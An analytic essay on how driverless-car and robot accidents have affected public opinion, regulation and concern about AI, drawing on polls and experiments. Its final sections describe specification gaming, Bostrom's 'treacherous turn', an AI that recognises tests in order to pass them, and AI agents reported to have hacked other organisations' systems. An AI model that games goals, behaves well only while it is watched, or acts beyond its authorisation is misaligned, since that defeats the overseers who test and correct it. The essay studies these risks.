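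The algebra is the same as for the learning curve. If the number of accidents grows by 60% a year, total attention per year eventually grows by about 26% a year when a is 0.5, stays flat when a is 1, and falls by about 21% a year when a is 1.5. So accidents could rise steeply, making the second premise true, while the public hears less about them every year. Nobody has measured a for robots. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats the spikes in press coverage after deaths in autonomous-vehicle crashes as short-lived, but the next death can still cause an equally large spike.

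Accidents can remain salient long after a technology becomes familiar. Flying has been routine for decades, yet an airliner crash anywhere in the world still leads the news because crashes are rare and kill many people at once. People seem to lose interest in accidents when they happen often. If robots became as safe as airliners, each serious accident would keep much of its power to shock, but frequent small injuries would probably get little attention, as minor car accidents do now.

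The first death may also matter more than the hundredth for a sound reason, which is that people learn more from it. Someone who starts with no opinion about how dangerous a robot is could reasonably estimate its death rate as

(deaths + 1) ÷ miles or hours of use

The first death doubles this estimate of the death rate, while the hundredth raises it by only 1%. So it is partly sensible for people to lose interest after many deaths, if they have taken in the rate by then. With cars, they may have stopped thinking about it instead.

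A new kind of accident can renew public attention. People learned little about humanoids when a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, so the first time a household robot kills a child will still be new to them. Attention to robots may therefore come in bursts, one for each new type of machine or victim, even if the total number of accidents rises steadily.

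## What robot accidents have done to public opinion and to rules

Only polls from both before and after an accident can show whether it changed people's minds. The longest run of such polls is about self-driving cars. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, has asked US drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in one.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, so an attentive driver would probably have seen her. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American transport accidents.)

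WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that Uber's software could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and that its designers had not allowed for jaywalkers. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking was off, and police found that the safety driver had been watching a television talent show. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, investigators assigned most of the blame to Uber.

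Before the accident, the share of drivers who told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December (Korosec, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, 2018). By spring 2018 it had risen to 73% (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018). The 10-point rise is unlikely to be chance if each survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points, as AAA's 2025 survey did, because the margin for a difference between two such surveys would be about 6 points.

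The accident therefore seems to have undone about two-thirds of the previous year's fall in fear. Korosec mentions other high-profile incidents in the same months, which may also have contributed. AAA's Greg Brannon told Michigan Public (2019) that media reports of such accidents had driven fear back up. In Insurance Journal (2019), he was less sure and suggested that people might fear the unknown.

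Uber had shut down its Arizona testing by May 2018, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018). A U.S. Senate bill that would have let companies put many more self-driving cars on the road failed at the end of that year. The accident probably hurt its chances, but several senators had objected to the bill before the crash.

### AAA's survey since 2016

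The other figures in the table come from Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016), *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* for 2019, Teslarati (2024) for 2021 to 2024, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Major accident since the last survey shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
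| Spring 2018 | 73% | Tempe |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise, San Francisco |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

The effect of the Tempe accident lasted until at least early 2019 but had gone by 2021. The largest rise in fear in the series, 13 points, came between 2022 and 2023, before the Cruise accident. Brannon linked low trust to high-profile crashes in which drivers relied too much on the technology already in their cars. If that explains the rise, accidents in cars that still needed a driver made people more afraid of self-driving cars.

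Some of the newly fearful had been undecided. The share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% in 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, to 9% in 2024. That leaves about 30% unsure in 2022. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* puts the unsure share at 25% in 2024.

AAA's research has produced mixed results. In its yearly survey, fear fell by 17 points between 2019 and 2021, but Bellon (2020), in *Americans Becoming More Leery of Autonomous Technologies*, reported AAA findings that Americans were growing less comfortable with driverless transport. A longer study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), surveyed about 2,000 people a year. Comfort with fully automated taxis fell over the period, while comfort with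 fully automated trains rose.

The foundation's researchers think media coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped these views, but they did not test this. They followed 316 drivers over time and found that 57% of those who had wanted full automation later preferred less, while 49% of those who had wanted no automation later preferred more. People at either end of a scale can move only towards the middle, so both shifts could partly be noise, and the 57% figure may overstate disillusionment with automation.

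### San Francisco, 2023

A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 because, according to Cruise, its software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not suspend Cruise until 24 October (California DMV, *Order of Suspension*, 2023). One reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the morning after the accident. Within days, Cruise grounded its whole US fleet (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate described executives as adversarial towards regulators (Welch, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, 2024).

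The press covered the law firm's report widely but perhaps not carefully. Luu, who published notes on the report, read five news stories about it and concluded that four were probably written by people who had not read it.

Cruise's suspension did not apply to Waymo, although KQED noted that the public was already pushing back against driverless cars in general. Cruise lost both of its driverless permits, according to the California State Assembly, and never carried passengers in the state again. Nationally, the share of people afraid of driverless cars barely changed, from 68% before the accident to 66% after it. People may have blamed the company instead of the technology, or fear may already have been so high that one more accident added little.

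### Waymo and Tesla in 2025 and 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). Braking that much removes at least 87% of a car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed. The child had only minor injuries. A competent human driver might have hit the child too, so it is doubtful that this was an AI accident.

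When a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the collision drew national coverage and a federal investigation within a week. NHTSA noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) described the investigation as the second recent one into how Waymo's cars behave near children, after one about school buses. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) connected it to a lack of public trust. Awan's news report, *NHTSA opens investigation after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child in Santa Monica* (2026), was submitted to Oregon's legislature as testimony.

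Less than a month after the crash, 71% of 5,119 American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*. Without responses to the same question from just before the crash, we can't tell whether the crash changed people's opinions. People seem especially worried about children. J.D. Power found that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in them to transport children.

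The accident did not stop Waymo's expansion. In August the California Public Utilities Commission approved the company's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo also stayed in business after a real accident similar to Stuart Russell's example of the cooked cat. In October 2025 a driverless car killed KitKat, a much-loved San Francisco cat, and Elon Musk responded that autonomy would save many pets (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

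Regulators reacted more strongly to incidents that hurt nobody. In June 2026 Waymo recalled over 3,800 cars that might drive into closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). A recall for this kind of fault usually means a software update. On 5 November three Waymos entered another closure (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later California barred Waymo from its freeways until the company can prove that its cars handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely.

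Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market, though the order covered only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also recalled all of its cars, for the closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

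The construction-zone incidents injured nobody, but they exposed a fault that Waymo had already tried to fix. Regulators evidently respond to the risk of future incidents as well as to the harm already done.

Tesla's crashes have had less visible consequences. Its driverless service grew from one metropolitan area to eight while reporters counted its collisions, and no suspension like Cruise's followed. The public may be more tolerant in Texas, where most of those cars operate. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

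### Riders, non-riders and cities

If contact with robots lowers fear, their spread could calm people even as accidents add up. Pew Research Center found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not.

But people who already like the idea of self-driving cars are more likely to ride in one. About 5% of adults had ridden, 7% were comfortable, and 2% were both. Riding could have changed nobody's mind if about three in ten of the people who were comfortable from the start had ridden, and only about 3% of everyone else had. Riders are not a cross-section of the public. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, which surveyed 8,567 adults, found that 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some college education.

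Living in a city with driverless taxis doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust them. Los Angeles County has hundreds of Waymos, but a university survey there between February and May 2026 found that only 5% of residents had recently used a driverless taxi and that most doubted the taxis were safe (MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). People are also wary where these taxis are rare. Britain has far fewer of them than the US, and 73% of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. The two surveys asked different questions, so this comparison is rough.

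Most Londoners are also uncomfortable with driverless cars, though they tend to expect them to become as safe as human drivers one day, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*. In the US, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that impressions of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more people considered using it. Accidents may therefore damage a company's image without keeping passengers away.

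### When an accident changes the law

In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the agenda. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such an event seldom leads to a law by itself. Officials must also see a problem they can act on, somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood must favour it. When these conditions coincide, a "policy window" opens, often briefly.

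Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event more strictly. It must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and affect a particular place or group. The public and officials must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on policy depended largely on whether an organised group was ready to press for change.

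Aviation shows how much it can take for accidents to change the rules. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress paid for better air traffic control, and a presidential adviser drew up plans for a single aviation agency. But Congress did not act on those plans and create the Federal Aviation Agency until August 1958, after two more airliners had collided with military jets that spring.

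No driverless taxi has caused a death toll close to that one, but in April 2026 California adopted new rules that address several years of complaints. Police can cite driverless cars, and local officials can order them out of an emergency area. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require more data, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

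The same rules opened California's roads to tests of heavy driverless trucks, a change the trucking company Aurora welcomed (ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026)). Accidents had helped create an opportunity to change the rules, and because the industry also had a proposal ready, the new rules allowed more robots as well as more oversight.

The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, soon sued to overturn the truck rules and cited Waymo's record as evidence of the danger. The union has jobs to protect and would probably have opposed driverless trucks anyway, but Waymo's accidents gave it an argument about safety.

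### Companies, kinds of machine and AI

People can respond to an accident by acting against the company, that kind of machine, or AI in general. The table sorts the clearest responses to each case by target.

| Case | The company | Driverless vehicles in general | AI as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber closed its Arizona testing | Fear rose 10 points | None found |
| Cruise, 2023 | California suspended its permits | No clear rise in fear | None found |
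| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Recall and federal investigations | None clear | None found |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Federal investigation | Local debate about school zones | None found |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Recalls and a state ban | None clear | None found |
| Tesla's driverless crashes, 2025–26 | None found | None found | None found |

Five of the six cases had consequences for the company involved, two for driverless vehicles in general, and none for AI as a whole. California's 2026 rules and the Teamsters' lawsuit would also count as consequences for driverless vehicles in general, but neither followed from a single accident.

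The empty column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a motor vehicle regulator has no power over chatbots. Opinion polls avoid this problem. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. But between 2023 and 2026, a period that includes most of these cases, the share who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points, so AI's driving probably didn't turn people against it.

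### Whether the reaction does harm

Brannon argued in 2019 that public acceptance matters because self-driving cars don't get drunk or distracted and should save many lives. If so, fear and suspensions could lead to more deaths by keeping people behind the wheel. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the think tank RAND estimated that introducing such cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

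Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, if regulators took the whole fleet off the road for three months and people drove all of its roughly 50 million miles instead, there would be about 155 more injury crashes. If people drove only half of those miles, since Waymo's cars drive many of them without a passenger, there would be about 61 more (25 × 3.77 − 50 × 0.67).

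No regulator has done that, and the measures they did take are harder to fault on these grounds. Cruise's cars crashed more often than Waymo's, so suspending them did not take the safest cars off the road. Waymo has shown its advantage on city streets but hasn't driven enough on freeways to show that it is safer there, so nobody can say that the ban has caused any injuries.

Defenders of scrutiny reply that it has helped make driverless cars as safe as they are. Outside investigators revealed that Uber hadn't designed its car to allow for jaywalkers, so every other company could learn from the mistake. Cruise might not have disclosed that its car dragged a pedestrian if a regulator hadn't asked questions. Scrutiny doesn't guarantee that a problem is solved, since Waymos entered construction zones again five months after the June recall and passed stopped school buses again after a fix. But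 those repeats suggest that the company's own tests had missed something, which is a reason for outside checks.

The argument about delay is strongest against responses that affect an entire type of machine, such as a national ban or a lasting fear that keeps most people from riding, but it is much weaker against a narrow order. California's freeway ban left Waymo's city service running, and the evidence that its cars prevent injuries comes from that service.

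## Whether concern about robots carries over to other AI

No driverless-car accident has clearly turned the public or lawmakers against AI in general. This may be because people blame someone other than the AI, which would make the fourth premise false, or because they blame the AI but don't think worse of other AI systems, which would make the fifth false.

### Who gets the blame

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes more blame than their control over it justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the technology is protected at the expense of its human operator.

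One of Elish's main examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error". The operators did make mistakes, but the plant's designers had left them to guess what was happening.

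Elish chose accidents that fit the idea, so they don't show how often it applies. In the accidents and near misses below, blame depended partly on who was judging.

| Event | Who judged | Whom or what they blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | News media and a presidential commission | Mainly the operators |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Criminal court | The safety driver, who pleaded guilty |
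| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Federal investigators | The safety driver and Uber |
| Cruise taxi, San Francisco, 2023 | California regulators | The company |
| Humanoid's kick, Xiangyang, 2025 | The museum | The robot's operator |
| Humanoid's lurch at a Chinese festival | News media | AI (wrongly, according to robotics researchers) |

People blamed AI only in the last case, a near miss that journalists judged from a video. Nobody put most of the blame on a mechanical part, even at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape.

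Courts can't blame an AI because it is not a legal person, so their verdicts don't show whether jurors would have blamed it if they could. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested this with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two of four cases in which generative AI had played a part in some harm, such as a scam with a cloned voice, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault.

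Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This shift could cost victims their compensation, because under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury recovers nothing. If jurors treat robots the same way, some of the blame they would assign to a delivery robot could fall on the pedestrian it knocked over.

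Outside court, people spread blame widely. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study of social media comments on automated-vehicle crashes, in which people blamed the driving system, human drivers and publicity about the vehicles. Manoli and colleagues cite two studies of robots that serve customers, in which people blamed the robot less than the firm using it.

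So the fourth premise is true of some people and some accidents, but the fifth may not depend on it. At Three Mile Island the operators took most of the blame, and the accident still severely damaged the whole American nuclear industry. People can blame an operator and also conclude that the technology is too dangerous for anyone to operate.

### From one AI to others

The best evidence for carry-over comes from experiments about software. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm, in Kentucky, was to make such mistakes, and the second group rated another person there.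 The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. When the researchers told participants that different contractors had built the algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the difference between algorithms and people disappeared. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Knowing more about AI did not change the effect, which also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology.

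Telling participants that the algorithms had little in common removed the difference, which suggests that they had not simply expected more mistakes from algorithms to begin with. The comparisons alone could not rule this out, because every participant had read about a failure.

Manoli and colleagues tested a broader kind of carry-over. Some participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, who deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. Others read about an assistant who downloaded ordinary software. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to act immorally. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general.

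The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations (d). For Manoli and colleagues, these come from the published averages and standard errors.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, three studies with news articles | 707 | Expected mistakes by another algorithm, compared with another person | 0.34 to 0.36 |
| Longoni and colleagues, with typical error rates given | 502 | Same | 0.55 |
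| Longoni and colleagues, parents judging family benefits | 201 | Same | 0.63 |
| Manoli and colleagues, first experiment | About 720 | Chatbot assistants after misconduct, compared with after ordinary behaviour | About 0.9 |
| | | Human assistants, same comparison | About 0.7 |
| Manoli and colleagues, second experiment | 684 | AIs in general, same comparison | About 0.8 |
| | | Humans in general, same comparison | About 0.1 |

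One AI's misconduct therefore made people think noticeably worse of all AIs, while one person's misconduct hardly affected their view of humanity. But even after reading about the misconduct, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally (3.61 out of 7) than humans in general (4.15). In the first experiment, where the groups were narrower, the carry-over was not significantly larger for chatbots than for human assistants. It is therefore fairly well established that people generalise from one AI to others, but less well established that they always generalise more about AIs than about humans.

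Other experiments also found carry-over. In *One Bad Apple* (2024), by Richardson and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 240 people used one AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When people's estimate of its accuracy at one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's skill at one task was a poor guide to its skill at another.

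None of these experiments involved a robot. Recent studies of robot failures test only whether people still trust the robot that failed. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and let them bet on the robot or a coin toss. Failures could make the robot seem less reliable, but later successes restored its reputation. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's trust after a failure depended strongly on how much they had trusted the robot beforehand. There seems to be no experiment in which people see a robot hurt someone and then give their opinion of chatbots.

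The results for software may overstate how much a robot accident would raise concern about other AI. Manoli and colleagues' assistant meant to cause trouble, whereas a robot might kick a child by accident. A humanoid also looks nothing like a chatbot, so people may see the two as less alike than two benefits algorithms. If so, on Longoni and colleagues' account, concern should spread easily to other humanoids but less easily to chatbots. Makers could make robots and chatbots seem more alike by advertising that their robots run on the same AI as a famous chatbot.

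The experiments also measured opinions within minutes, and Manoli and colleagues suggest testing people again weeks or months later. Someone who reads about a robot accident today may use a chatbot a hundred times without trouble before reading about another. If trust in AI recovers as the AI succeeds, as it did for Violette and colleagues' robot, the effect could be gone by then.

### Distrust is different from fear of catastrophe

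Even lasting distrust might not be the kind of concern that the fifth premise requires. People who worry about advanced AI mostly fear that it will be too competent, whereas a robot that steps on a toddler looks incompetent. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) gives the abstract of a study in which people assumed that an AI that fails at a task humans find easy must also be poor at harder tasks, which is often untrue.

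If people reason this way about robots, an accident could make them less worried about superintelligence. They might decide that a machine unable to notice a child can't outwit a government. They would then both trust AI less and fear it less, but the surveys used in these experiments would measure only the loss of trust. An accident that looked deliberate or clever would be more likely to make them more worried.

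### Whether humanlike machines cause alarm or trust

Seth Herd, who wrote the forum post in favour of seeing AI as humanlike, argues that the public could become alarmed before AI is truly dangerous. People know that other people can be dangerous because they have their own goals and find ways to achieve them. Herd expects AI agents to seem more like people as developers give them memory and let them keep learning. The agents would still draw strange conclusions and act on them in ways no person would, and Herd expects people to find this combination disturbing. If that happens while the agents are too weak to do great harm, the public would have time to demand caution.

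Herd holds this view only weakly, and concedes that making agents more humanlike could also speed up AI progress. The argument is about software agents as well as robots, though the effect would presumably be stronger with a robot because it is in the same room as its owner.

The main counter-argument is that friendly, useful machines make people less cautious. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a voice and a human name, Iris, even when hazards suddenly appeared. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists overestimating AI's abilities and trusting its output too much among the main risks of describing AI in human terms.

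This evidence doesn't refute Herd, because it mostly concerns people using an AI that seems to work, while Herd is interested in what happens when an AI behaves disturbingly. People who overestimate a machine's abilities could also become more frightened of it once they stop trusting it. But if serious accidents are rare, almost every owner's experience will be reassuring, and any alarm will have to come from news about other people's robots.

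Herd also expects campaigners for AI rights to be natural allies of people who fear AI, since both groups object to creating what amounts to a new species. *AI Awareness*, by contrast, warns that debates about what AI wants or deserves could distract from problems of control and safety, and says this happened to a limited extent after claims that Google's chatbot LaMDA was conscious.

### Whether robots are needed at all

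American concern about AI was already high in 2026, when few homes had a robot more advanced than a vacuum cleaner. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples. The questions differed, but in every survey more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In a separate September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

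Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans the same question about AI since 2021, with a slightly different introduction in the first year. The table shows the answers alongside results from AAA's surveys on self-driving cars.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 54% |
| 2022 | 38% | 55% |
| 2023 | 52% | 68% |
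| 2024 | 51% | 66% |
| 2025 | 50% | 61% |
| 2026 | 52% | Not available |

Nearly all of the rise in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Concern then stayed level while driverless taxis spread. If robots were increasing concern about AI, it would probably have grown over those years.

Fear of self-driving cars rose by almost as much between 2022 and 2023. AAA blamed crashes involving driver assistance, but concern may also have spread from chatbots to cars, the reverse of the fifth premise. Yearly figures can't show which rose first, and something else may have affected both. In the two years after 2023, fear of the cars fell by seven points while concern about AI barely changed.

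Software also caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computer systems that year. These attacks are closer to what people fear from advanced AI than a humanoid's kick is, because the agents pursued a goal in ways nobody had authorised. But they can't explain the high level of concern either, because Pew did its survey in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

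Jobs are a more likely explanation. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly. There seems to be no comparable figure for robot accidents, so it is unclear where they rank among people's worries. The figure on jobs suggests that robots could increase concern about AI by replacing warehouse workers or drivers, even if they don't hurt anyone.

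*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most people who heard about a robot accident would therefore already be uneasy about AI.

A robot accident could still make people care more about AI risk. Of the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll who were concerned about human survival, about half were only "somewhat" concerned. People may also say a risk concerns them when a pollster mentions it, but otherwise rarely think about it. The experiments on carry-over have the same problem, because participants answer questions about other AIs straight after being told about a failure. A better test would be to wait some weeks after a widely seen robot accident, ask people which problems worry them most, and count how many mention AI unprompted.

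Robot accidents may have more potential to change opinion outside the United States. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). An accident in those countries would be less likely to add to existing worry, and could be the first bad news about AI that many people take seriously.

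## What robot accidents show about the risks of more capable AI

Robots fail for very different reasons, so people who start worrying about AI after a robot accident could be right to worry and still have misunderstood the accident.

### Competence and aims

A failure of competence happens when a machine can't do what its makers want, such as a humanoid robot that doesn't see the child in front of it. In a failure of aims, the machine capably pursues something its makers did not want, like Stuart Russell's imaginary robot that cooks the family cat.

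Most known robot accidents look like failures of competence. In March 2023, for example, a self-driving Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said the software had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had discarded lidar data that showed the bus correctly, according to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA.

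Clear cases of AI pursuing an unintended goal are easier to find in software than in robots. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

Greater capability tends to reduce failures caused by a system's limited ability and worsen those caused by a wrong aim. A car with better perception hits fewer buses, but a system with the wrong aim does more harm as it finds more effective ways to pursue that aim. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and earning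 money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable.

A robot's failure of competence is weak evidence about the aims of future AI, because we should expect clumsy robots whether or not advanced AI turns out to have harmful aims. But Cruise didn't know what its software had learned about buses until one of its taxis hit a bus. Developers who know that little about a model might also miss a wrong aim.

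Outsiders often can't tell which kind of failure they are seeing. A self-driving taxi that passes a stopped school bus may have missed the stop sign, or it may have detected the sign but given stopping too little weight relative to finishing the trip. The second would be a small failure of aims, but both would look the same on video.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argued that accidents involving everyday robots could eventually make people less careful about advanced AI. The table breaks the argument into steps and compares each with the record of driverless taxis.

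| Step | Record of driverless taxis |
|---|---|
| 1. AI runs vehicles, household robots and weapons, mostly well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at innocent people | Fits, though taxis tell us nothing about weapons |
| 2. Investigators blame the AI's judgment; some people want tighter oversight and others want smarter systems | Fits in part, since investigators also blamed people and companies |
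| 3. Smarter systems have fewer accidents | Fits in part |
| 4. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is | Some do |
| 5. Past warnings look foolish and industry has invested heavily, so work on general AI continues | No test |
| 6. A general AI behaves well in a closed test environment, and better as it gets smarter | No test |
| 7. Its makers release it, and it turns against them | No test |

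The third step compares smarter machines with less smart ones, so Waymo's advantage over human drivers isn't enough to support it. Driverless crash rates fell in 2025, but Waymo's advantage has lately stopped growing. Intelligence also isn't the only cause of Waymo's safety. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI.

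Some people have already drawn the conclusion in the fourth step, or one close to it. *Social robots that save lives*, published by the venture-capital firm a16z, treats safe driverless cars as an encouraging sign of how humans can get along with "our new intelligent companions". But one driverless-taxi company's good safety record doesn't even show that another company's cars are safe, as The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out while defending Waymo. Polls suggest that most Americans haven't become complacent.

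Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so. While its makers can correct it or switch it off, behaving well helps it whatever its aims are. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer needs to behave. Bostrom adds that an AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who study the failure trust the next system they build too much.

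Driverless taxis don't provide a test of this idea because nothing suggests that they plan around their makers' tests. An invented example shows why good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims when a system can do so. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having harmful aims, and that systems with good aims always pass a certain test. If harmful systems can't hide their aims and pass only 5% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of harmful aims to about 0.6%. If they can recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass cuts it only to about 9.5%.

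BP made a mistake like the one in the fourth step before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. According to CBS News, a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its refining processes were safe. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) wrote that the injury figures had created a false sense of confidence. A refinery can prevent injuries such as falls and cuts without making an explosion less likely.

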